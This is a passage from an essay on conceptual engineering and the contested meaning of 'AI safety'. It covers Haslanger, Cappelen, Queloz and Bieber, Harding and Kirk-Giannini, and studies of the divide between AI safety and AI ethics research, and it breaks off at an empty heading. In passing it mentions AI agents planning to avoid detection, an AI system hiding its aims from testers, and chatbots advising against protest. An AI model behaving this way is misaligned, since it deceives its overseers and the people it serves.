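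Haslanger's best-known answer concerned the word "woman". Roughly, she proposed that a woman is somebody whom society subordinates because of real or imagined bodily features that people take as signs of a female role in reproduction. She meant the definition to expose an injustice, and it implies that a just society would have no women in this sense. In the volume that Burgess and colleagues edited, she admits that the definition wrongly excluded some women, including those who are prevented from presenting as women. A definition that suits a theory of injustice can be a bad guide to whom we should call a woman in everyday speech.

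Haslanger also distinguishes the manifest concept, which people think they are applying, from the operative concept, which they apply in practice. In her example, her son's school district counted pupils as "tardy" if they arrived after the 8:25 bell. Her son told her that nobody was ever tardy on Wednesdays, because his teacher didn't hand in the attendance sheet until after the first period. If the district had moved the deadline to 8:30, it would have changed the manifest concept but not how his teacher recorded lateness on Wednesdays.

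An AI company's definition of "safety" could differ from its practice in the same way. The company might define "safety" as preventing catastrophe, while its staff approve any model that refuses a list of offensive requests. Anyone who wants to change what the company means by "safety" would have to change the tests as well as the definition.

Kevin Scharp thinks some concepts are themselves defective. He counts truth among them because of sentences such as "This sentence is not true". If the sentence is true, it is not true, because that is what it says. If it is not true, what it says is correct, so it is true. The contradiction depends on two rules. One lets us infer from a statement that the statement is true, and the other lets us infer the statement from the claim that it is true. Scharp proposes two new concepts, "ascending truth" and "descending truth", each of which keeps one of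 the rules in full.

Scharp wants his replacements for the concept of truth to be used only in specialised work, such as theories of how sentences get their meanings. Everyone else can go on saying "true", much as engineers design bridges with Newton's concept of mass, which Scharp also considers inconsistent. A defect in a concept is a reason to replace it only where the defect causes problems. By that standard, "AI safety" could be too vague for a contract but still good enough for a conference title.

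### Six things to do with a troubled word

Cappelen and David Plunkett list four responses to a defective concept: live with it, improve it, replace it for some purposes, or abandon it if it is beyond improvement. Improving a concept can mean narrowing or widening it, and replacing it may take several new words instead of one, which makes six options.

| Option | What people do | Example |
|---|---|---|
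| Keep | Go on using the word as before | Engineers use Newton's "mass" to design bridges |
| Narrow | Apply the word to fewer things | "Lunch" once meant a light meal at any hour, and now means a midday meal |
| Widen | Apply the word to more things | "Marriage" came to include same-sex couples |
| Split | Use a separate word for each kind of thing | Mineralogists found that "jade" covered two minerals, which they call jadeite and nephrite |
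| Replace | Give the concept's job to a different concept | Chemists stopped explaining fire by "phlogiston", a substance that burning things supposedly gave off, and explained it by oxygen |
| Abandon | Stop using the word for its old purpose | Americans stopped classifying people with one black grandparent as "quadroons" |

An abandoned word may still be useful. Haslanger points out that historians need "quadroon" and "spinster" to understand the society that used them.

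People who want a new meaning must also decide whether to keep the old word or coin a new one. Chalmers's numbered terms suggest that coining is cleaner. Cappelen gives several reasons for sometimes keeping the old word. Words affect people in ways that have little to do with meaning, which is why the Coca-Cola company would lose a lot of money if it had to rename its drink. Many same-sex couples would have rejected an invented word in place of "marriage", even if it carried all the same legal rights. A familiar word also lets people who will never meet recognise that they are discussing the same topic. Cappelen is less sure of another reason, that a word such as "family" may help to sustain the institution it names, so that changing the word changes the institution.

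These reasons help explain why people fight over "AI safety" instead of inventing a new name. They are also grounds for suspicion, because someone who gives a respected word a new meaning keeps the respect people had for the old meaning.

### Does a new meaning change the subject?

P. F. Strawson objected to Carnap's method in 1963. Philosophers now usually summarize his objection as the worry that changing a word's meaning changes the subject. For example, if a patient asks whether a drug is safe, and the manufacturer says yes because it defines "safe" as "approved by the regulator", the manufacturer has answered a different question.

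Cappelen replies that small changes of meaning need not change the topic. Two people may call Jill smart while having slightly different standards for smartness, and a third person can still truthfully report that both said Jill was smart. Similarly, people a century ago and people today can both be talking about families, even if they would count different households as families.

Sarah Sawyer, in another chapter of Burgess and colleagues' volume, separates a word's meaning in a community from the concept it expresses. She imagines that the standard definition of "rape" in 1800 applied only outside marriage. Anyone who said then that a husband could rape his wife would have broken the linguistic rules, but would have been right. Sawyer's account explains how people in 1800 and people today can disagree about the same thing. If every change in definition changed the subject, defenders of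 the old law could have dismissed their critics as not knowing what "rape" meant.

These replies support some revisions, but they don't show how much a word's meaning can change. Cappelen treats being about the same topic as basic and does not try to define it, and *Inscrutability and Its Discontents* (2020) raises a worry about this part of his account. Haslanger accepts that at some point there is too little overlap, and asks whether the "war on drugs" is a war or only a metaphor.

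Sawyer's reply also requires a single subject that both sides were already discussing. A researcher who works on biased lending and one who works on superintelligence probably don't share one. If either persuaded the other to adopt a new meaning for "AI safety", the one who was persuaded really would have changed the subject.

### Who controls what words mean?

Cappelen thinks conceptual engineers face a deeper difficulty because nobody controls the facts that give words their meanings. Many philosophers accept externalism, the view that meaning depends partly on things outside speakers' heads. For example, people were talking about H₂O when they said "water" long before anyone knew what water was made of.

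On this view, a word's meaning can depend on how somebody first introduced it, how later speakers passed it on, and the whole pattern of its use since then. Nobody can change that history, and much of it was never recorded. Cappelen adds that speakers would not necessarily control a word's meaning even if it depended only on what was in their heads, because wanting a word to mean something need not make it do so.

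He recommends trying anyway. He says that people make most arguments about how the world should be with little hope of changing it, as when they argue about crime in Baltimore. He reports that he failed to get his way even over speed bumps on his own street.

Other philosophers think he exaggerates. *Inscrutability and Its Discontents* rejects his claim that the way words get their meanings is beyond human understanding, and argues that his most radical conclusions fail without it. Steffen Koch, in a reply cited in Queloz and Bieber's *Conceptual Engineering and the Politics of Implementation* (2021), distinguishes immediate control by one person from slow control by many. People may have the second kind of control over meanings, as they do over the climate. Henne points out that how words get their meanings is no mystery to anyone who thinks meaning is just an abstraction from how people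 use words. On that view, people can change a word's meaning by changing how they use it, and the remaining problem is practical.

Haslanger replies that feminists have greatly changed how people understand gender, partly through their books. She also credits legal changes, the contraceptive pill and the decline of the "family wage", which was meant to let one man support a household. Her example shows that people can help to change a concept on purpose, but it doesn't show how much they can achieve by argument alone.

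The history of "AI safety" offers some support to both sides. If Krueger is right, people worried about extinction broadened the term's meaning on purpose but then lost control of it.

### How new usage spreads

Most proposals to change a word's meaning fail because few people adopt them. Haslanger's definition of "woman" is famous among philosophers, but it has not changed how most people use the word. Philosophers call this the implementation problem, which Thomasson describes as the question of how to modify a concept once one has worked out how it should change.

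People who promote a new concept may also bring about the opposite of what they wanted, as Gibbons warns in *Conceptual Engineering and the Dynamics of Linguistic Intervention*. *Rational Conceptual Conflict and the Implementation Problem* adds that other people often have good reasons to obstruct the change, especially where reformers most want one. This seems to be the case with "AI safety", since a researcher whose grants depend on a broad meaning has good reason to resist a narrow one, however good the arguments for it are.

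Some institutions regularly change how words are used. The World Health Organization periodically revises its international classification of diseases. Doctors, insurers, lawyers and drug companies use it because a great deal depends on doctors meaning the same thing by a diagnosis. Similarly, in law, a central authority in each jurisdiction decides what legal terms mean, and lawyers learn the accepted concepts in their training. Scientific bodies can also redefine terms in their own fields, as astronomers did with "planet".

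Schools and textbooks change meanings more slowly. Pupils learn the concepts of past mathematicians and biologists before they can question them, so Queloz and Bieber regard education as a way of implementing earlier conceptual engineering. Publishers' style guides have a similar but smaller effect, since writers must follow them to be published. In all these cases, someone can check how people use a word and penalize them for departing from the prescribed meaning. For example, a pupil may fail an exam or a lawyer may lose a case.

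Repetition can change a word's meaning without any official definition or penalty. Victor Klemperer, who studied the language of the Nazis while living under their rule, observed that they increasingly restricted "heroism" to reckless military courage. For twelve years, newspapers, broadcasts and schoolbooks praised soldiers as heroes. After the war, Klemperer met young people who sincerely wanted to correct their education but fell back into Nazi ways of thinking whenever somebody mentioned heroism. His evidence is personal observation, but it suggests that people can absorb a new meaning without noticing, which makes the change harder to resist than an official definition.

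Reformers without an institution or a propaganda machine have to persuade people. Isern-Mas (2023) suggests in *Implementing Conceptual Engineering* that they learn from social movements and public opinion campaigns. The struggle over "marriage" was partly such a campaign, but a change in the law also gave officials a reason to use the word in its wider sense.

### Who may decide for everyone else?

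Philosophers usually regard the difficulty of spreading a new concept as a problem to overcome, but Queloz and Bieber think it is also a protection. They imagine a democracy with a Ministry of Conceptual Engineering that could get the whole population to adopt any concept it chose, and give two reasons not to create one.

The first reason comes from the political theorist Judith Shklar, who thought that people should design institutions with past abuses of power in mind. However wise the ministry's first officials were, their successors might use its powers to oppress people. The second reason concerns consent. Citizens judge a government by their concept of legitimacy, and the ministry could give them one that the government was bound to satisfy. Their consent would then result from the government's power instead of limiting it. Letting citizens vote on each new concept would not solve this,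 because the ministry's earlier work would already have influenced their votes. Queloz and Bieber extend the argument to private bodies, including corporations.

One objection is that some existing concepts are oppressive, and making concepts hard to change protects the oppressive ones. Queloz and Bieber answer that powerful people tend to benefit from those concepts and would probably take over any new means of controlling them. This is a good reason not to create the ministry, but it does little to help the people those concepts harm.

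Queloz and Bieber accept some central control in fields such as medicine and law, where people need a common vocabulary. They recommend that this control be limited to a particular domain, exercised openly, and held by people whom others can hold to account, for instance by voting them out. They also say that their argument weakens as the amount of control decreases. Nobody has anything like a ministry's control over "AI safety", but laboratories, funders and governments all define it for people who had no say in the definition.

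AI laboratories do badly on the first check. OpenAI trains its models to follow its own safety policy, and people use those models for schoolwork, medicine, politics and almost everything else. The laboratories' record on openness is mixed. Anthropic published its restriction on AI research with Claude Fable 5 but planned to hide each time it applied the restriction. Accountability is weak, since customers can move to another company but can't vote out the people who wrote the policy. A company that chooses the tests by which people judge "safety" is also like the government that designs its own concept of legitimacy. It can choose tests that its models will pass, and anyone who accepts those tests will have to conclude that the models are safe.

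A funder has less reach, because its definition directly affects only the people who apply for its grants. It can spend its money as it likes. It can easily be open about its criteria, but applicants have no vote on them. If one funder paid for most of a field, researchers would have to describe their work in its terms, and their students would learn to do the same. Having several funders with different definitions would protect against this better than having one funder with a good definition.

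Governments are the most accountable of the three where voters can remove them, and their laws are public. They also have the most power, because they can punish people who ignore their definitions. How dangerous that power is depends heavily on the domain. A legal definition of safety for self-driving cars gives officials little control over political argument, but one covering chatbots' answers about politics could help a government suppress criticism. The Oversight Board's study, in which some models advised against protesting, shows how reasonable such suppression could sound.

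Queloz and Bieber don't object to people who only propose a definition and argue for it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini, for example, can't make anybody use "AI safety" in their broad sense. But if a government or a major funder adopted their definition and required others to follow it, the three checks would apply, however good the definition was.

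## Should "AI safety" cover every harm from AI?

Harding and Kirk-Giannini favour a broad definition of AI safety, which they call the Safety Conception. It covers all research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from the development or use of AI. Research on biased hiring software, or on harm to the workers who prepare training data, would count just as much as research on superintelligence.

They expect many researchers to accept this broad definition on hearing it (Haslanger's "manifest concept"), but think those researchers often work with a narrower one (her "operative concept"). Wikipedia's article on AI safety contains both. It defines the field as preventing accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences of AI, and then describes it as particularly concerned with existential risks.

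### Two narrower definitions

The Catastrophic Conception limits AI safety entirely or mainly to large-scale harm from future systems. The Engineering Conception makes it a branch of safety engineering. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that safety engineering must mean more here than wanting to prevent harm, or this conception would be the same as their own definition. They take it to define the field by its methods, such as listing the ways a system could fail, estimating how likely each one is, and recommending how to reduce the total risk.

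The three definitions sort research projects differently:

| Research project | Safety Conception | Catastrophic Conception | Engineering Conception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing whether hiring software puts women at a disadvantage | Included | Excluded | Included if it uses engineering methods |
| Arguing that intelligent machines would have reasons to seek power | Included | Included | Excluded |
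| Teaching a model to notice unfamiliar inputs | Included | Included only if researchers link it to a future catastrophe | Included |
| Asking whether a government may let AI decide who gets housing | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |

### What the concept is for

According to Harding and Kirk-Giannini, a concept of AI safety should both explain why the research people already regard as typical of the field belongs together and help reduce harm from AI.

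Harding and Kirk-Giannini think only the aim of preventing harm unites philosophical work on power-seeking machines with technical work on how models handle unfamiliar inputs. A focus on catastrophe does not unite them, because most technical researchers experiment on today's models, and their methods could help against small harms as well as large ones. Harding and Kirk-Giannini add that a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because the text it learned from contained both. They also regard some possible catastrophes, such as AI permanently destroying democracy, as larger versions of problems that researchers on social harm already study.

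These examples show that some research on different harms overlaps, but the overlap may not extend to the whole field. A developer can use much the same methods to filter hate speech and bomb recipes out of training data, but that filtering would do little about an AI system that hides its aims from the people testing it. A shared aim may therefore unite AI safety only loosely, much as the aim of curing disease unites medicine even though heart surgeons and psychiatrists train separately and read different journals.

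### Three imagined research communities

For the second purpose, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three communities of researchers. In the Safe Scenario, the community ranks projects by how much harm it expects them to prevent, and politicians choose which experts to consult by how much those experts know about preventing harm. In the Catastrophic Scenario, only catastrophic harm from future systems counts. In the Engineering Scenario, all harm counts, but researchers must use engineering methods and politicians consult only engineers.

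They argue that the Safe Scenario would prevent the most harm because the other two communities give some useful projects low priority before considering their merits. They also think the Catastrophic Scenario would encourage gatekeeping. Suppose two teams run the same experiment on a current model, and only one says that the result will help to control future superintelligence. Only that team's work counts as AI safety, although both teams have learned the same thing. People who already accept the Catastrophic Conception are the most likely to say this about their work.

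Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that researchers on social and catastrophic harms should publish in the same places, and that politicians should hear from both groups. They also conclude that AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that funders of AI safety should consider proposals that never mention catastrophe.

Their comparison favours the Safe Scenario from the start. The community in that scenario has a broad field and a rule of funding projects on merit, but their definition supplies only the broad field. People could adopt the definition and still give grants to their friends, or to research on whatever harm was in the news. A fairer comparison would give all three communities the same imperfect grant committees.

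The comparison also leaves out everyone who works outside "AI safety". If the people in the Catastrophic Scenario ignore biased software, researchers in a separate "AI ethics" field may still work on it. The public cares about the total harm from AI, and two well-funded fields might prevent as much of it as a single combined field.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini could answer that politicians listen mostly to the field called "AI safety". There is some evidence for this. Lazar and Nelson (2023), in *AI safety on whose terms?*, observed that big companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing systems. They thought a purely technical approach was inadequate and called for a "sociotechnical" one, which examines AI together with the people and institutions around it. When they wrote, the British government had just put £100 million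 into a taskforce on AI models. The Edinburgh Futures Institute noted that the taskforce later sought advice mainly from technical experts and specialists in national security. However, the taskforce had "frontier AI" in its name, not "safety", so its choice of experts may have had little to do with the label.

### Harms that people dispute

Even the broad definition leaves out many moral questions about AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini exclude much research on power and legitimacy. For example, if a government let an AI system decide who gets public housing, citizens could object that nobody had given the system that authority, even if it decided well. They also exclude work that mainly seeks justice for people AI has already harmed, and work on explaining decisions to the people they affect when the explanations would not prevent future harm. Finally, they exclude research on using AI for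 good, such as in new forms of political representation.

These exclusions keep the definition from covering everything, but they may disappoint some of the researchers it is supposed to welcome. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, objected to the broad label on behalf of people concerned with social harm. He was responding to Kamala Harris, who had said that AI policy must address threats to individuals and communities as well as to humanity. Chen thought this was clever politics, but he feared that once activists accepted "safety" as their goal, they would get audits and reporting requirements and lose the chance to challenge surveillance or the declining power of workers.

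He compared this with the Truman administration's defence of black Americans' "right to safety" from mob violence. He cites the political scientist Naomi Murakawa, according to whom the administration defined the danger as "lawless violence", which made lawful violence by the police seem legitimate. Reformers then worked on modernising the police. One historical comparison can't show that AI policy will go the same way, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition gives Chen's worry some support. It would bring his allies into the field while leaving out some of their questions about power.

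A more serious difficulty is that work in AI safety, according to a footnote by Harding and Kirk-Giannini, assumes that certain outcomes are harmful and that people can measure whether they occur. Research that challenges either assumption is often outside the field. These assumptions are reasonable for car crashes, because nobody disputes that a crash is harmful.

It does not work for disputes over censorship, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini do not discuss. Suppose one researcher designs a filter to stop a chatbot from telling jokes about ethnic groups, because she thinks the jokes harm those groups. Another designs a way to remove the filter, because he thinks it harms free expression. Both projects aim to prevent harm from an AI system, so both count as AI safety. A committee can't rank them by merit until it decides which researcher is right about harm, and the definition places much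 of that argument outside the field.

The committee's members would therefore apply their own view of harm and call the result "safety". The Foundation for Freedom Online accuses the field of doing this already. The narrower definitions are less open to the accusation, since almost everyone agrees that burns and human extinction are harmful.

### Would catastrophes lose priority?

People worried about extinction object for a different reason: they fear that research on catastrophes would get less attention if it had to compete with research on every other harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that catastrophe research would lose only its automatic priority. They argue that a community that judges by merit will still put it first if it prevents more harm than other research, and should give it lower priority if it prevents less. They suspect that it does not have more merit than other work,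 but they give no estimate.

The size of the possible harm is a reason to doubt this suspicion. Suppose there is a 1% chance that AI will kill all eight billion people. A project that reduced this to 0.999% would save 80,000 lives on average, which few projects on lending software could match. Both percentages are guesses, however, and a project that doesn't change the risk saves nobody. Even if the guesses are right, they show only that a broad field should put catastrophes first, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini would agree with.

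To justify a separate field, people who favour the narrow meaning need to show that reviewers in a broad one would misjudge the merit of projects. Harding and Kirk-Giannini unintentionally support this case when they note that researchers find it much easier to do and assess technical work on existing systems. A grant committee can count the women whom hiring software wrongly rejected, but has no similar way to tell whether a project prevented an extinction. A conscientious committee might therefore keep choosing the projects with measurable results. Hospitals face a similar problem, and some keep beds free for emergencies because less urgent patients would otherwise fill them.

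The researchers who feared extinction built a field of their own. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) describes how people influenced by effective altruism and longtermism developed it through online forums, careers advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. The paper calls these people an "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. A student might discover the subject on a forum, take a job at an AI company and keep reading the forum's research. Extinction might never have received this much sustained attention if it had been a minor topic within a field about all harm.

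Such concentration also has drawbacks. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that by working apart from universities, these researchers escaped academia's burdens but perhaps lost some of its strengths. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), by Ahmed and colleagues, found that the community relied heavily on trust and reputation, and that a fairly small group had much influence on policy. If its members share a mistake, they may have few colleagues who would notice it.

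Supporters of the narrow meaning also worry that if polite answers count as safety, a company could spend its safety budget on them and neglect the danger of losing control of AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini object that under the narrow meaning, a company could talk about distant catastrophes while resisting effective regulation. Both concerns are plausible, and a company could mislead people about which harms it is working on under either definition.

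Harding and Kirk-Giannini's reply is therefore right that a broad definition of "AI safety" does not require anyone to neglect catastrophes. It is less convincing as a prediction of what real committees would do. The danger of neglect is a reason to reserve some money and staff for catastrophic risks, but a funder can do that without restricting the term "AI safety" to them. The danger also counts against the proposal that companies stop having separate teams, since a specialised team can protect work whose results are hard to measure.

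### The case for engineering methods

Defining a field by its aim lets in anyone who claims to share it. A company can say that almost any improvement to a model is meant to reduce harm, a problem Ren and colleagues found with many safety tests. Engineers expect a safety case for each use of a system, so they can ask for more than good intentions.

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) connect AI safety with this older tradition. Engineers developed new safety practices for aircraft, medicines and the internet as each technology spread, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think they should do the same for AI. The two also argue that treating AI safety as a project about extinction may drive away researchers who want safe systems but doubt the extreme predictions, and may lead members of the public with the same doubts to resist useful safety measures. Some safety work, such as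 testing whether a medical program works on patients unlike those in its training data, doesn't depend on a belief in superintelligence.

However, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want a field with room for many approaches, so they don't support the strict Engineering Conception. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reject that conception because it excludes both philosophical arguments about power-seeking machines and proposals to license AI models according to the computing power used to train them. They also say traditional safety engineering has never dealt with anything like an AI that acts on its own.

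Engineers can answer part of this objection. Before they build a new machine, they ask how it might fail, and an argument that intelligent machines would seek power could be a first step in answering that question. Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that research on badly chosen rewards can count as identifying hazards. But an engineer's methods can't settle who should hold a licence to build powerful AI. Those methods are a good standard for judging much AI safety work, but they exclude too much to define the whole field.

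### Which papers count as AI safety?

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's practical case depends on the factual claim that a field's boundaries influence what its members study. Several groups have examined AI safety research, but they started with different ideas of what to include.

For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh searched two large databases for papers about AI with words such as "safe", "robust" or "align" in their titles, summaries or keywords. They found 2,666 papers and added 117 more that were connected to 11 influential ones. They kept 383 after excluding papers that were not mainly about AI, did not clearly address safety or were useful only in one narrow application.

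Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted these papers into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with "noise and outliers", such as wrongly labelled training examples or damaged images that cause a model to make mistakes. The smallest dealt with "undesirable behavior", and included papers on machines that alter their own code and a few on extinction. The researchers conclude that AI safety research is much broader than its association with existential risk suggests.

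The review shows that researchers do a lot of safety work that has nothing to do with extinction. It is weaker evidence about what "AI safety" means, because the sample could include a paper on "robust" learning in which that phrase never appears. The search also ended in November 2023 and left out most unreviewed papers and all discussions on forums such as LessWrong, where people worried about extinction often publish.

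Ahmed and colleagues looked only in those places and deliberately excluded the separate "AI ethics" community. They found a field whose members generally want to prevent long-term catastrophes. An earlier survey, *AI safety* (2020), by contrast, counted AI ethics and AI policy as parts of AI safety. Researchers have to decide what "AI safety" covers before they can count papers about it, so the counts can't show which definition is right.

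### How far apart are safety and ethics?

Other studies treat safety and ethics as two fields and measure how far apart they are. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 papers on AI safety. They used a language model to score how much each paper engaged with the other field and how much it combined ideas from both. They then checked 272 of the scores by hand, including those for every paper the model had first placed in an unusual category.

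They classed 95.4% of the papers as "disengaged". 59 papers engaged closely with the other field and combined its concerns with their own, while 32 attacked the other field or rejected its approach. Another 72 combined some ideas without discussing the disagreements. About 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never referred to the other field.

The label "disengaged" sounds more hostile than it needs to. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but their scoring also includes papers whose subjects gave no reason to discuss them, such as a paper about blurred images, which doesn't imply a refusal to think about injustice.

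They did find good reasons for the fields to cooperate on particular problems. Some methods for reducing toxic language make a model more biased against marginalised groups, so a safeguard against one harm can cause another. Protecting privacy can also make it harder to train a model that withstands attacks. Yet none of the 59 papers that bridged the fields dealt with resistance to attacks, although about 20% of the disengaged papers did. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend that the two communities work together on shared problems rather than merge, and warn that forcing their ideas together could dilute both.

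Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied who writes papers with whom. They began with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used 114 safety keywords, 102 ethics keywords and a language model to narrow these down to 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. A paper counted as "pure" safety or ethics if it matched only that field's keywords. Of the 6,442 papers, 44.6% were pure safety, 45.9% were pure ethics and 9.5% were mixed.

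The main result is that 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same field. If two groups of similar size chose co-authors at random, the figure would be about half. Safety researchers worked with other safety researchers in 73.5% of their collaborations, and ethics researchers worked with other ethics researchers in 68.2% of theirs.

The division is real but less complete than these numbers suggest. The three percentages are exactly consistent with a calculation that included only safety researchers and ethics researchers. But 51% of authors with at least two papers matched keywords from both fields, so Roytburg and Miller must have left these people out or assigned each of them to one side. The 51% may be too high, because a single keyword could make an author "mixed". For example, "interpretability" counted as a safety word and "transparency" as an ethics word.

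Roytburg and Miller also call the links between the fields fragile, because they depend on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest co-author chains between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of this dependence therefore arises because a few researchers have very many co-authors, and little of it comes from the division between safety and ethics.

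Another comparison supports the same conclusion. Of the pairs with one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, 16.9% were connected by a chain of at most five co-author links, while Roytburg and Miller would expect 21.5% by chance. The share was higher for pairs of safety researchers (23.6%) but lower for pairs of ethics researchers (15.0%).

### Does the label cause the division?

None of these studies can show that the term "AI safety" keeps researchers apart. Roytburg and Miller assigned the labels themselves, and someone they called a safety researcher might describe their own work differently. People usually write papers with colleagues who share their training and methods, so the two fields might look just as separate if both were called "AI safety". The groups may also have adopted different names because they were already working separately.

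Money is another possible cause. Ahmed and colleagues describe how the FTX Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, made grants in 2022 that expanded the community worried about extinction. The fund collapsed within a year, but the community survived. The grants probably influenced what people worked on, but Bankman-Fried wanted to support this kind of work and might have done so whatever it was called. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say that funding and the differences between the communities may be the main causes of open hostility between the fields, but they studied neither.

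Researchers also disagree about the facts and tend to have different values, and sharing a label would not change their views. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, reject the picture of two opposing camps, but think the conflict comes partly from disagreement about how likely an uncontrollable AI is. Researchers concerned with ethics mostly consider this a negligible danger for the foreseeable future, while those concerned with extinction expect it to become possible if the technology keeps improving. The first group tends to give priority to people who are already disadvantaged, and the second to the greatest number of people, including future generations.

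Some people from the different groups work together. In November 2023 Lazar helped to organise a workshop at Stanford for researchers on safety and on fairness (Stanford HAI, *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, 2024). Kirk-Giannini and Krueger, who works on existential risk, later helped to write a shared list of research topics, *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, 2025). It acknowledges past conflict between the groups but finds that their aims overlap considerably. It uses "AI safety" in a broad sense, but its contributors may have cooperated because they already agreed on what to study.

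A funder could test whether the label affects who applies for grants and what they propose to study. It could offer the same grants to two randomly chosen groups of universities, calling the subject "AI safety" in one invitation and "preventing harm from AI" in the other, and then compare the applications.

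## Would separate words work better?

Harding and Kirk-Giannini want a single broad name for all research that aims to prevent harm from AI. Others blame the single name for much of the arguing and would give each kind of work its own name.

### Extinction and fair loans

Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as wanting one name for the project of "having AIs not kill everyone" and another for getting banks to make fair loans with AI, because he thinks it is usually wiser to think about different problems separately. Yudkowsky also said that most people in the field of AI bias scorn the risk of extinction, and he guessed that they were broadening every term for work against extinction in order to end that work.

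Alondra Nelson, who led the work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, gave Albergotti a different history, in which academics and companies' trust and safety teams had always defined AI safety broadly and the British government had tried to narrow it. The early uses of the phrase fit Yudkowsky's version better, but he offered no evidence about motives. The case for two names doesn't depend on who used the term first, because either way a reader who sees "AI safety" on a grant programme has to ask which problem it means.

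Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, suggested using existing words for specific dangers: "If you're talking about deepfakes, talk about deepfakes." Listeners already know what a deepfake is. But a university department or government office that deals with many dangers still needs a short name that covers all of them.

Yudkowsky's replacement was "AI notkilleveryoneism". It would be hard to stretch this name to cover biased lending, but a government probably wouldn't use it for an institute. The name never spread far. A March 2023 post on the website of his research institute, MIRI (2023), mentions an "AI notkilleveryoneism (alignment)" problem. The writer presumably added the older word in case readers didn't know the new one.

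Andrew Critch and David Krueger had tried a more sober vocabulary in 2020. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020) explains that they separated "existential safety" from safety in general, and "delegation", or handing tasks to AI, from "alignment". They also used "prepotent AI" for a system that would transform the world and that people could not stop, whether or not it had humanlike intelligence. Some researchers adopted "existential safety". "Prepotent" is more exact than "superintelligent", but few people outside the field would guess what it means.

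### Dangerous instructions and offensive opinions

Another proposal, from within the effective altruism movement, would separate preventing disasters from limiting what AI may say. The proposer asked whether developers should stop chatbots from explaining how to make poison out of household ingredients, and whether they should stop chatbots from joking about religious figures. The proposer guessed that almost everyone would say yes to the first and that many people would strongly object to the second. If both restrictions are called "safety", support for the first also helps the second.

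The proposer also wanted people who worry about extinction to admit that restrictions can do harm. For example, a government could make every answer conform to Xi Jinping Thought, or a company could make its chatbot promote its products. Some people might prefer a small chance of extinction to living with machines that push opinions on them.

A user called Yitz had already made a related complaint in September 2022, in "Public-facing Censorship Is Safety Theater, Causing Reputational Damage", a post listed in LessWrong's *Censorship*. Yitz feared that people annoyed by filters in the name of safety would stop listening to warnings about extinction. Someone who attended a 2024 meeting of White House advisers told Albergotti of a similar worry, that grouping content moderation with biological weapons might turn "AI safety" into another name for "woke AI".

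The line between instructions and opinions clearly separates instructions for making poison from offensive jokes. It is less clear when a chatbot tells a depressed teenager that suicide is reasonable, because that answer is an opinion that could kill somebody. Copyright is also a problem, as the proposer recognised, because a chatbot that refuses to reproduce a novel is restricting what it says for a reason unrelated to disaster or offence.

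The guess about public opinion is plausible, and pollsters can examine it by asking about each goal separately. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) describes a survey in Germany and the United States that distinguished safety, accuracy, reducing bias and promoting ideals for society. The researchers hypothesized that Republicans would accept moderation for safety more readily than moderation against bias, because safety fits conservative ideas of protection. That hypothesis suggests why someone who wants a filter might prefer to call it a safety measure.

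### Doubts about the word "safe"

Nate Soares doubts that "safety" is a good name even for preventing extinction. He argues that a machine too weak to be useful is safe, but building one doesn't require a research field. He also thinks the word attracts people who would refuse any risk, however large the benefit. His own goal is for AI to make the long-term future go very well, which includes more than survival.

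When Soares does call a powerful AI "safe", he means that deploying it carries no more than a 50% chance of killing over a billion people. That standard is far lower than the one people expect in air travel. Soares reasons that the hard part is getting the risk from a machine powerful enough to matter down to 50%, and that engineers who managed this could probably reduce it much further. He preferred the word "alignment", though he had noticed that its meaning was shifting too.

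The computer scientist Andrew Ng would drop "AI safety" for nearly the opposite reason. In *The Difference Between “AI Safety” and “Responsible AI”* (2025), written in the week of Vance's speech in Paris, he compares AI to a laptop rather than an aeroplane. People can do good or harm with a laptop, but it makes little sense to ask whether laptops are safe, whereas a badly built aeroplane may crash even with a skilled pilot. He therefore prefers "responsible AI", which puts the duty on the people who build and use applications.

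The later attack on Hugging Face fits this comparison poorly, because agents that plan to avoid detection resemble a faulty aeroplane more than a misused laptop. Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), published the same week as Ng's letter, uses aircraft to make the opposite point, comparing an exclusive concern with misuse to worrying only about who the pilot is and ignoring the aeroplane.

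Ng's term, "responsible AI", doesn't separate much either. He wants it to cover fake pornography, misinformation, addictive products and faulty medical diagnoses. He also hopes the change of term will speed up AI's benefits, and he thinks the Bletchley summit wasted time on science fiction. A person who fears extinction and adopts his term would therefore concede part of the argument over which risks matter.

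### Accidents and attacks

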